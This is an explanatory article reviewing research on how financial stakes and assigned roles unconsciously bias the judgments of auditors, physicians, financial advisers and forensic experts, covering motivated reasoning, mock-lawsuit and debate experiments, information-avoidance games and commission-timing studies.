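# Unconscious bias from financial stakes in auditors, physicians and paid advisers

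## What unconscious financial bias means and how it is tested

Unconscious financial bias is the tendency of a professional's honest judgment to drift toward the conclusion that earns them more money. Researchers in psychology, economics, accounting and medicine study it mainly in people whose job is to give an impartial opinion but whose income depends on what they conclude, such as auditors who check a company's accounts, physicians who choose treatments and advisers who recommend investments. It matters to regulators because many rules against bad advice assume that the adviser knows the advice is bad.

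The best-known and most extreme statement of the idea is *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997 by the business-school researchers Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein. They argued that it is "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective while the companies they audit hire, pay and fire them. They opened with Phar-Mor, a discount drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992 after overstating its earnings by $985 million over three years. Its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed the fraud, and a jury found the firm liable to a group of investors. Those investors contended that the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had passed him over for extra profit-sharing when he sold too few of its services. The researchers thought that auditors very rarely collude with clients, and that most audit failures come from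 people who are trying to be fair.

Economists who model auditing treat bias as a choice the auditor makes in response to incentives. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes models by Antle, DeAngelo and Simunic in which the auditor chooses between a thorough audit and collusion with the managers. In DeAngelo's version, which *Does Size Matter?* (2000) summarizes, the auditor and client depend on each other, so the auditor has an incentive to report favorably and keep the account. The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation discourages this. If there is too much bias, the remedy in these models is a larger penalty.

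Psychologists replied that nobody can deter what people do not know they are doing. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000 to remove conflicts of interest instead of improving training or strengthening sanctions. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, agreed that sanctions can reduce deliberate bias but not unconscious bias. However, he disputed the 1997 claim that auditor independence is "impossible", which rested on experiments about a mock lawsuit. When he had students play auditors and managers, social pressure from fellow auditors canceled the bias. "Impossible" does seem too strong. It is more useful to test the weaker claim that honest experts favor whoever pays them and that the threat of punishment does little to correct this.

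### Bias, misconduct and who pays

A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone who owes others an impartial judgment gains from one particular answer. An auditor with a conflict of interest may still get the accounts right. Sincere bias occurs when a person's judgment shifts toward their interest and they believe it is fair. In knowing misconduct, the person reports something they do not believe. In 1988, the American accounting profession's code of ethics prohibited members from acting to "knowingly misrepresent facts", a rule that sincerely biased auditors can obey because they believe what they report.

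Unconscious bias can turn into deliberate fraud over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe how this might happen to an auditor. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. In the second, objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful, so the auditor accepts a slightly worse practice. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did. This is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, not a finding. But it means that evidence of eventual fraud does not show whether the misconduct was deliberate from the start.

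Companies pay their own auditors. The managers who prepare a company's accounts can drop an auditor who objects to the accounts. A favorable opinion protects the audit fee and anything else the accounting firm sells to that client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues report that by 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits.

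Physicians earn money from patients and insurers, often for services they both prescribe and perform, so they can earn more by recommending treatment. Some own shares in the clinics or pharmacies they refer patients to. Drug and device companies also give them free samples, meals and travel.

Financial advisers often live on commission, which a product's seller pays them when a client buys, so they earn nothing by advising a client not to buy. Stock analysts at investment banks have a related problem, since their employer wants business from the companies they rate. In 2000, 99 percent of brokerage analysts' recommendations were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", even though the NASDAQ index fell 41 percent that year. That figure is equally consistent with analysts who knew their ratings were too favorable and analysts who sincerely believed them.

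Asking professionals whether their financial interests bias them does not settle the question. In 2000, Gary Shamis, an accountants' representative, told the SEC that the accountants he represented "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". An unbiased auditor would say this, but so would one who was lying or unaware of being biased.

### How people come to believe what suits them

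Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. The standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes two goals a person may bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods that seem best for finding it. A directional goal is the desire for a particular answer, which leads the person to use the memories, beliefs and rules of inference most likely to produce it.

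The theory is useful here because Kunda put a limit on the second kind of reasoning. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they manage to build one. But their search for material is biased without their noticing, and they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different answer. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists.

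Her evidence came from many areas of psychology. Experimenters led some people to believe that caffeine was bad for their health and others that it was good, and the first group reported having consumed it less often recently. The effect had limits. People who had just endorsed a law restricting free speech opposed the law less than a comparison group did, but they still opposed it.

This predicts that a fee will bias a paid expert's judgment calls, where a competent colleague could defend either answer. For example, a fee could affect an auditor's estimate of how much of a debt a customer will repay, but it should not make the auditor believe that an empty account holds cash.

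Kunda acknowledged that the case for her proposed mechanism, the biased search through memory, was "by no means ironclad", because most of the evidence for it was indirect. An older objection was that people may reach a convenient conclusion simply because their earlier experience makes it look likely. An auditor who has spent ten years with honest clients has some reason to trust the next one, even without wanting to. Kunda answered with experiments in which people say something they do not believe and then shift their opinion toward it. The shift disappeared when the experimenters gave people a tranquilizer, which is hard to explain by inference alone. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still build on her distinction between the two goals, but they list as an open problem how to tell motivated bias from other processes that would look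 the same. They also leave open whether a material incentive can set off motivated reasoning by itself or only when the person's self-image is involved.

### Three tests of sincerity

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they look for situations in which a sincere person and a pretender would act differently. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment that used three such situations at once.

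They recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same file about E-Settle, a firm for sale. The agents first gave price advice that both the buyer and the seller could see. Each agent then wrote a private estimate of the firm's value, which went only to the experimenter, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance.

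One test for unconscious bias is whether people's private judgments match their public ones. If the agents had only been knowingly slanting their advice to serve their clients, the slant should have disappeared in private. In private, sellers' agents valued the firm at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of $7.8 million. In their open advice, the two sides had differed by $7.4 million on the most a buyer should consider paying and by $6.8 million on the least a seller should consider accepting. The gap was, if anything, a little wider in private.

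A match of this kind is good evidence against plain lying, but it does not show how the belief arose. The agents had already committed themselves in public and may have repeated themselves to avoid looking like hypocrites. Moore and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that people often bring their beliefs into line with what they have said, and that working professionals would feel the pressure more. That is plausible, but it changes the explanation, because the agents would then have come to believe their own advocacy without misreading the file.

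If people know the true answer and are hiding it, rewarding them for accuracy should lead them to reveal it, but the $3 reward did not. The 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review relied on a similar result from the mock lawsuit, where paying people to predict a judge's ruling accurately had no measurable effect on their bias.

Neither result of this test is conclusive. If the bias survives, the reward may have been too small, since three dollars is little compared with an audit fee. The reward may also have come too late. In studies that Kunda reviewed, a demand for accuracy reduced bias if people heard of it before they saw the evidence, but had no effect if they heard of it afterward. Some errors with no motive behind them, such as hindsight bias, also persist when people are rewarded for accuracy. If the bias disappears, that does not prove people had been lying, because they may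 have believed their first answer and thought harder about the second.

**Do people bet on their own figures?** After giving their private figures, the agents could bet on them. A bet doubled the reward to $6 and halved the permitted error to $1.5 million. Agents had reason to accept if they thought the professors' figure was most likely close to their own, and to refuse if they knew their own was slanted. In a second version of the experiment, with another 112 people, 57 percent of the agents took the bet, but only 25 percent were close enough to win it. The agents did not seem to know when they were right in either version.

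Advisers who buy for their own accounts the same products they sell to clients provide a version of this test outside the laboratory, with far more at stake. A costly mistake with their own savings is strong evidence that they believed in the product, but it doesn't show where the belief came from, since they may have held it before taking the job. To show that a stake or a role caused a belief, an experimenter has to assign the stake or role, as Moore and colleagues did when they put people on the buyer's or the seller's side.

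### Knowing about a bias without knowing its size

Sincere people believe their judgment is fair, or as fair as they can make it. Their bias is unconscious, in the strict sense, only if they are also unaware that anything is influencing that judgment. Writers on this subject tend to use "sincere" and "unconscious" as if they meant the same thing.

The E-Settle agents were sincere by the tests above, but they were partly aware of their bias. When asked how far their role had biased their private figure, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average of 4.6. However, they underestimated the size of the bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the second version, buyers' agents put the effect at $0.61 million and were $2.6 million too low, while sellers' agents put it at $1.14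 million and were $2.4 million too high. The answer scale stopped at $3 million in either direction, which may have lowered the averages a little, but this can't explain most of the gap between the reported and actual bias.

So "unconscious bias" is best read in the weaker sense, as a bias whose size people do not see, even if they suspect it exists. This may be harder to fix than a bias they don't suspect at all, because someone who suspects a small bias makes a small correction and then feels entitled to trust the result.

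It also complicates the argument about penalties. Bazerman and Loewenstein, like their critic King, concluded too hastily that sanctions can't affect a bias because it is unconscious. A person who is partly aware of a bias can be frightened into working harder against it. In the studies Kunda reviewed, people did reason more carefully when they would suffer for a mistake, although most of them had no stake in the answer to begin with. Moore and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that penalties work, which is that the client's displeasure is immediate and certain, whereas a lawsuit is years away and will probably never come. But they concede that nobody in their experiments faced punishment for fraud, so their results don't show whether a serious threat would have narrowed the gap.

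## How being assigned a side changes judgments of fact and fairness

The E-Settle experiment used role assignment, in which researchers randomly assign people to one side of a dispute and compare their judgments of the same facts. The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. It is one of the mock-lawsuit experiments behind the 1997 claim that auditor independence is impossible.

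### The motorcycle case

Participants worked in pairs on a lawsuit adapted from a real one in Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony, and both knew the pages were the same. They also knew that a Texas judge had seen the material and decided how much the motorcyclist should get, but they did not know the amount, which was $30,560.

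Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe the procedure. Before bargaining, each person wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and a best guess at the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle out of court, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. The driver started with $10. Every five minutes both sides submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint; otherwise, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. Pairs who never agreed got the judge's award, and by then each side owed $25,000 in fees. A motorcyclist in such a pair ended up with 56 cents, compared with $3.06 for one who settled at the judge's figure in the first round. Both sides did better by agreeing early, as long as they expected roughly the same award.

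The experimenters varied only the point at which participants learned their roles. One group learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before opening the file. The other group read the file, wrote down both figures and learned their roles just before the bargaining began.

When pairs knew their roles from the start, plaintiffs predicted a much higher award from the judge than defendants did. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) compared such experiments and found that the gap between the two sides' predictions was $25,491 wider in these pairs than in pairs who learned their roles late. That difference is more than 80 percent of the award. The gap between the settlements each side considered fair was $26,031 wider. The effects were 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread) for the judge's award and 1.09 for fairness,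 and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Pairs who knew their roles early also failed to settle more often. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a later experiment in which three of the four researchers used the same case with business students, whose results counted toward a course grade. Twenty-six pairs knew their roles from the start and bargained without further help. Their guesses about the judge were $21,783 apart on average, and 35 percent of them failed to settle. Another 23 pairs first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Across both groups, pairs who failed to settle had been $41,800 apart, compared with $6,562 for pairs who settled.

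### Why the timing of the role matters

In the 1995 experiment, pairs who learned their roles after reading the case file settled more often than pairs who learned them before. By the time the bargaining began, everyone had a role, the same file and the same money at stake. If people had only been exaggerating to get a better deal, both groups would have settled equally often. The difference suggests that a role biases people's judgment mostly when they have it in mind as they read.

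The written guesses are weaker evidence on this point than they look, because people in the late group wrote theirs before they had a side. Their role could not have affected those guesses, and the design all but guaranteed a small gap. Only the settlements show what happened once these people had a side. But the late group differed from the early one in two ways, since they had read the file without a role and had also written down a neutral figure. They may have stuck to that figure just to be consistent. In Autor's notes, the explanation for both is that people find it easier to read in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. A third group that read the file, learned its roles and only then wrote down a figure would separate the two effects.

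The argument about timing therefore rests on the settlement rates, where the main replication was weakest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As in 1995, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored a model with no effect at all. The effects on judgments replicated better. Schwardmann and colleagues put them at 0.65 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.39 for the judge's award, about half the original size on average. Hippel and Hoeppner consider their replication successful, which seems right for the judgments but generous for the settlement rates.

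Studies of how people handle the facts once they have a side provide more direct evidence. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), students bargained over wages as a union or as management. They remembered more of the facts that favored their own side, and those with the most lopsided memories also had the most self-serving ideas of a fair wage. In the 2019 replication, how heavily participants weighed each legal argument accounted statistically for the whole effect that assigning roles early had on settlement.

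Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, measured this change in weight. They asked 149 students in Bonn to rate pieces of evidence in harmless everyday stories. In one, a bystander was 95 percent sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. The students then played interns for either the prosecution or the defense in a theft case built from the same kinds of evidence. They read the file, spent 20 minutes sketching an argument for their side, predicted the verdict of a real court and rated the evidence again.

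Interns for the prosecution lowered their rating of the evidence for innocence by 125 points, on a scale from -500 to 500, and hardly changed their rating of the evidence for guilt. Interns for the defense lowered their rating of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and hardly changed their rating of the evidence for innocence. Both groups looked up favorable and unfavorable evidence about equally often, but gave the unfavorable evidence less weight after reading it.

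In this experiment, 64 percent of the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defense's. Neither group still had a reason to favor its side, because the role was over and the only bonus, €5, was for predicting the verdict correctly. When Engel and Glöckner raised the bonus to €100, payable to one participant in ten, the figures were 56 and 40 percent. Each difference is only borderline significant on its own, but the two are similar in size. The students who took longest over their predictions showed little bias in the first experiment, though the second did not clearly confirm this.

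These interns gained no money if their side won, so being assigned a side can bias people even when they have no financial stake. The mock litigants had both a side and a financial stake, as does an auditor paid by the client. If working for a side is enough to cause the bias, a smaller fee from the same client might not reduce it much.

### Debaters who had fifteen minutes to prepare

Students who argue over ten dollars may be inexperienced, but competitive debaters defend assigned positions as a serious hobby. In a 2022 study in the American Economic Review, Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The tournaments randomly assign teams to support or oppose a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare, without any research. The debaters answered questions just before the debate and again just after it, about an hour later.

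Debaters answered questions about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, they judged how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free Schengen Area. They also estimated the chance that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the position rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved their chances of a cash prize. To measure attitudes, the researchers had debaters divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

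Before anyone had spoken, the two sides' factual beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points and their confidence by 5.9 points, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their charity choices hardly differed.

The debate did not bring the two sides together. Afterward they were 5.1 points apart on the facts and, at the two tournaments that repeated the confidence question, 7.9 points apart in confidence. A small gap in charity choices had also become statistically significant. None of the changes between the two surveys was reliable on its own, and a modest narrowing could have gone undetected. But the debaters had been listening to each other, since they could name 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. About four-fifths of the post-debate gap on the facts remained the next day.

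Thompson and Loewenstein found that their negotiators' ideas of fairness became less self-serving after bargaining. The difference may arise because negotiators gain by agreeing, while debaters gain by winning. If so, hearing the other side mainly helps people who have a reason to agree.

The debaters had no file to read and had to think up their own arguments, so biased reading can't be the whole explanation. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the gap in confidence. It seems that bias can enter whenever people gather the points they will later base a judgment on, whether from a document or from their own thinking.

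Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as overconfident in their assigned position. The tournaments' adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, predicted the debaters' bias fairly well and even overestimated the factual gap.

### Forensic experts who believed they had a client

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists advise courts on how dangerous an offender is and, unlike litigants and debaters, are supposed to be neutral whoever hires them. Their neutrality is hard to test in real trials because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

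For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues paid 108 experts to review the same offender files. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. All of the experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations.

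The largest effect is about as large as the effect on predictions of the judge's award in the original motorcycle case, and more than three times the average effect among debaters. But it is the top of a range, so it overstates how much a typical score moved. The researchers claim an allegiance effect in only some of the experts. Even so, trained people using standard instruments scored the same offender differently depending on who they thought their client was.

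The participants do not seem to have noticed their own bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent them their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but this did little to change how they saw themselves. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described the general attitude in the field as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

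### Short tasks, small stakes and roles nobody chose

Effects found in the laboratory are probably larger than those elsewhere. Across all three measures, Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect only 21 percent as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest this is because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose disputes with plenty of room for bias. The effect also varied greatly by topic among the debaters. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the factual gap was more than three times the average, while on some other motions there was hardly any. No single figure from these experiments can be applied to a working professional.

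The short duration of the tasks looks like less of a problem. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Within about 40 minutes of learning their roles, 50 percent of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of those arguing against it and 40 percent of those playing judges. The gap was about the same in a semester when students had known their roles for five days, and Spamann notes that an earlier study found a similar bias in students who had spent over 30 hours on a case. The bias appears quickly and does not obviously grow over a few weeks, but these experiments did not test the effect of working with the same client for many years. Spamann also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is compatible with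 70 percent of the students being unbiased, so a large average effect need not mean that everyone is affected.

The stakes were small, and raising them has given unclear results. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues offered some debaters €50 for accuracy and others €5. The larger prize made no difference to the factual gap. It reduced the gap in confidence from 9 points to 5, but that drop could be due to chance. Even with the €50 prize, bias cost each debater only about €2 in expected winnings, so neither this test nor the E-Settle experiment, with its $3 reward, shows what a serious penalty would do.

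Most participants were also told to argue for a side, whereas auditors are told not to. The forensic experts are the best evidence that a duty to be neutral does not remove the bias. Engel and Glöckner describe a 2008 experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated alleged cheating at a university. Some worked for the university and others for the student, and all were told to be fair and objective. Their verdicts still favored their own side by about 17 percentage points.

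Finally, professionals and clients choose each other, often because of views the professional already holds. These experiments assign sides at random to remove that selection, so opposing experts in a real dispute may disagree more than we would predict from these experiments.

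## How ambiguity lets people believe what pays

Assigning people a side produced a large bias on some questions and hardly any on others. Kunda's theory suggests this is because an ambiguous question gives people more material to build a plausible case for their side. Economists have tested this idea with simple games in which they control exactly what players know.

### Choosing not to know

Moral wiggle room is uncertainty or ambiguity that lets a person act selfishly while still seeing themselves as fair. The term comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). The study used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money each player gets and the other has no say. Option A gave the decider $6 and the other player $1. Option B gave them $5 each, so being fair cost the decider $1. When deciders could see all the payments, 74 percent chose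 B.

In the hidden-information condition, deciders still knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but they did not know which of two games a coin flip had selected.

| | Game with a conflict | Game without a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Decider $6, other player $1 | Decider $6, other player $5 |
| Option B | Decider $5, other player $5 | Decider $5, other player $1 |

Deciders could click a button, at no charge, to find out which game they were playing. About half did not click. Among those playing the game with a conflict, the share choosing the fair option fell from 74 to 37 percent.

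Not clicking gives players a good excuse for taking the extra dollar. If they don't know which game they are playing, A and B are both worth $3 to the other player on average, so taking the dollar seems harmless. In the game where the players' interests conflicted, everyone who didn't click took the $6, while three-quarters of those who did click chose the fair split. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

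Other excuses besides ignorance also worked. Regner (2016) describes two more conditions from the experiment. In one, two people made the decision instead of one, and either could secure equal payments for everyone, yet more people chose selfishly. In the other, the computer chose at random for anyone who took too long. Some people ran out of time, although the time allowed seems to have been enough.

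The button might explain part of the result, because clicking takes some effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, removed these differences by making deciders open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other player's payments. Fifty-three percent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. Only half of the 54 students were deciders, so these percentages are rough, but the effort of clicking is no longer a good explanation.

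The average effect is smaller than in either of these experiments. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information.

Some of the people who avoid information would have been selfish anyway. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, in Scientific American, reports that people who sought the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who were simply given it, which suggests that more altruistic people are more likely to look. But the total number of altruistic choices also fell when people could avoid the information, so some people who would have been fair if they had known the facts were selfish without them.

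The hidden-information games show that people will use uncertainty as an excuse, but not that they are sincerely biased. A decider who doesn't press the button knows the odds are even and holds no false belief about the other player's payment.

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, came closer to measuring a belief. Participants chose between a fairly equal split and an unfair option, which was less generous and made the other person's payment depend on a lottery. Some participants knew that the lottery had a 50 percent chance of paying out, while others did not know the odds. People usually dislike such ambiguity, but participants chose the unfair option more often when the odds were unknown.

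*Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), an earlier version of the work, reports that deciders took this favorable view of the lottery even when accuracy earned them money. The effect disappeared when the researchers held deciders to the attitude toward ambiguity they had shown before they had any reason to like it. Writing down a neutral figure early may have worked the same way in the motorcycle case.

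It is less certain whether people use unknown odds to excuse more selfishness than known odds. In a bachelor's thesis, Muharam contrasts Haisley and Weber's result with that of a 2018 experiment by Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, and sees no consensus.

### A simple model of convenient belief

A small model makes the role of ambiguity easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

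Suppose a person's honest reading of the evidence is m, and they end up believing b. They gain s for each unit by which the belief rises, so s is their stake. Moving away from the honest reading has a cost, which depends on c and grows with the square of the distance. The person ends up with the belief that maximizes

s·b − (c/2)(b − m)²

Raising b a little adds s to the gain and c(b − m) to the cost. The best point is where the two are equal, which gives

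b = m + s/c

The bias therefore equals the stake divided by c, which measures how hard it is to distort one's judgment. In Kunda's terms, c is high when a respectable case for the convenient answer is hard to build.

Suppose an adviser who earns a commission on a fund has to estimate its yearly return. An honest reading of the evidence gives 5 percent, and the adviser's stake is 1. If the fund has a long public record, there are few ways to reach a higher figure, so let c be 2. The adviser then believes the return will be 5.5 percent. If the fund is new, the adviser can choose which older funds to compare it with and which years to count, so let c be 0.5. The adviser then believes the return will be 7 percent. The bias is four times as large, even though the commission and the adviser's character are the same.

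The model also predicts that bias rises with pay. Doubling the stake doubles the bias, to 1 point for the old fund and 4 points for the new one. Experiments with auditors test this prediction.

Ambiguity also makes distortion more rewarding. The adviser's net gain from departing from the honest reading is s²/(2c), which is 0.25 for the old fund and 1 for the new one. An adviser who understood this might prefer to work with new funds.

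The stake can be something other than money. For the students who played interns in the theft case, s would be something like the wish to do well for their side. A reward for accuracy acts like a higher c.

The model is wrong about large stakes because it sets no limit on the bias, so a big enough bonus would make anyone believe anything. In Kunda's account, c should rise steeply once a belief goes beyond what a competent colleague could defend.

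### Learning the commission before or after the evidence

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether advisers need to deceive themselves to give biased advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client, and one of the investments paid them a commission. Some advisers learned which one before they evaluated the investments, and others learned afterward.

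Advisers who learned about the commission earlier gave more biased advice. Everyone knew about it by the time they made a recommendation, so advisers who only wanted the money would have behaved the same way in both groups. The effect of timing disappeared only when the researchers removed every justification for recommending the investment that paid the commission. In the model, a task without any such justification has a very high c.

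*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) extended the design in online experiments with more than 9,000 advisers. The products were two urns of five balls. Urn A held three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so a draw was worth $1.20 on average. Urn B was equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. An adviser who didn't know which it was would also value a draw from B at $1.20.

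Each adviser then saw one ball from B. A worthless ball raised the chance that B was bad from 50 to 75 percent and lowered the average value of a draw to $1.00, so an honest adviser would recommend A. An adviser who earned a 15-cent commission on B had a conflict of interest, but one who gave little thought to the ball could keep thinking the two urns were about equally good and take the commission without feeling guilty.

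Saccardo and Serra-Garcia first randomized the order in which advisers saw the ball and the commission. When the two pointed to different urns, 79 percent of advisers recommended the urn that paid them if they saw the commission first, compared with 62 percent if they saw the ball first. When the two pointed to the same urn, the order made no difference. Advisers who saw both on one screen gave about as much self-serving advice as those who saw the commission first.

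The 17-point gap measures the effect of when advisers learned about the money. Timing leaves a lot unexplained, since most advisers who saw the ball first still recommended the urn that paid them. Some of them probably knew it was the worse urn. Others may have misread the odds, since more than a tenth of advisers recommended the worse urn even when the better one paid the commission.

The beliefs that advisers reported afterward fit self-deception only loosely. On a scale where 1 means updating exactly as probability theory requires, advisers scored 0.38 for balls that suited their commission and 0.31 for balls that didn't. They neglected both kinds of evidence, but the inconvenient kind slightly more. Advisers who had chosen to see the commission first, and did, took less account of both kinds of ball than those who had chosen to see the ball first and did. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call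 the evidence that seeing the commission first leads people to suppress bad news "suggestive, though weak". Seeing it first may mostly make people careless with evidence, which favors whichever product pays the commission.

### Who wants to be able to fool themselves

In their main experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see their commission or the ball first. When the choice was free, 55 percent of the general sample chose the commission, as did 45 percent of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. The researchers charged some advisers 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one of the two orders. Of those charged for seeing the commission first, 41 percent still chose to. In a separate group, 30 percent paid to see the ball first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia describe the choice to see the ball first as a demand for moral commitment, meaning that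 people want conditions that make it harder to favor themselves.

There is good evidence that many of these people understood that the order could bias them. Of the advisers who chose the ball first, 41 percent of the general sample and 53 percent of the professionals said they wanted to limit their own bias. Hardly anyone who chose the commission first gave that reason. In a later task, 55 percent of those who preferred the ball first chose not to learn their commission until they had made a recommendation, compared with 31 percent of the others.

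It is less clear that the 41 percent wanted to deceive themselves. Some people may just like to know what they are earning. When the researchers cut the commission to 1 cent, 13 percent still paid 5 cents to see it first, so they can't have been doing it for the money.

Another experiment removed this kind of curiosity as a motive by having third parties choose the order for an adviser without seeing the information themselves. Among third parties who earned money if the adviser took the commission, 58 percent chose to show the commission first, compared with 44 percent of those who earned money if the adviser served the client. Some people evidently understand how the order affects advisers, but the difference was only 14 points, so many of the choices had nothing to do with strategy.

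The researchers also tested whether the order itself changed the advice, or whether selfish people simply asked to see the commission first and would have given selfish advice whatever they saw. They gave advisers their preferred order only three-quarters of the time. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had asked to see the commission first were about 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the urn that paid them. Among advisers who got the opposite order, there was no difference between the two groups. So the order did affect the advice, and even advisers who had asked to see the commission first gave more honest advice when they saw the ball first.

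In the simple model, doubling the commission from 15 to 30 cents quadruples the gain from distortion, but the share of advisers who paid to see the commission first rose only from 41 to 44 percent. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that a larger commission makes the choice feel less like a moral dilemma, so people have less need for an excuse. They also multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100, with only 275 and 110 advisers respectively, and found no significant change in the effect of seeing the commission first. Neither test measured total bias, which could still rise with pay.

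Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) registered a laboratory replication in April, also titled *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, which is due to run until February 2027. They plan to recruit at least 300 people, who will play many rounds and see the outcome of each, so the experiment could show whether the effect of the order lasts as people gain experience. They will also change the commission, which in the original was always for recommending the worse urn, though advisers did not know this. The sample is large enough to test the effect of the order, but probably too small to test who prefers which order or what difference getting the preferred one makes. Lai and colleagues say they do not expect to replicate those results.

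### Which tasks leave room for bias

Of the things that leave room for bias, vague standards have the strongest evidence behind them. In *Bribing the Self*, the timing of the commission no longer mattered when advisers had no way to justify the investment that paid it. An adviser told to "recommend a suitable fund" can justify many choices, while one told to "recommend the cheapest fund that tracks this index" has almost no room to justify a different one. Accounting rules that call for an estimate are closer to the first instruction. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Saccardo thinks that making judgments less ambiguous could reduce self-deception by financial advisers.

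Uncertain outcomes make distortion easier because nobody can be sure beforehand that the convenient forecast is wrong, and one bad result afterward is weak evidence that the advice was bad. A client sent to the bad version of urn B still had a 40 percent chance of winning $2, compared with 60 percent from urn A. An adviser would need to track results over many clients to notice a pattern, and has little reason to do so.

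It probably also matters whether the professional knows who will be harmed. An auditor who signs misleading accounts doesn't know which investors will rely on them to buy shares next year. The other players in Larson and Capra's experiment were anonymous, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia recruited clients only after the advisers had given their advice. These experiments are consistent with the idea that it is easier to be unfair to someone unidentified, but they don't test it, because neither pair compared these strangers with people the decider knew.

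## Influence and selection: two ways money can produce favourable opinions

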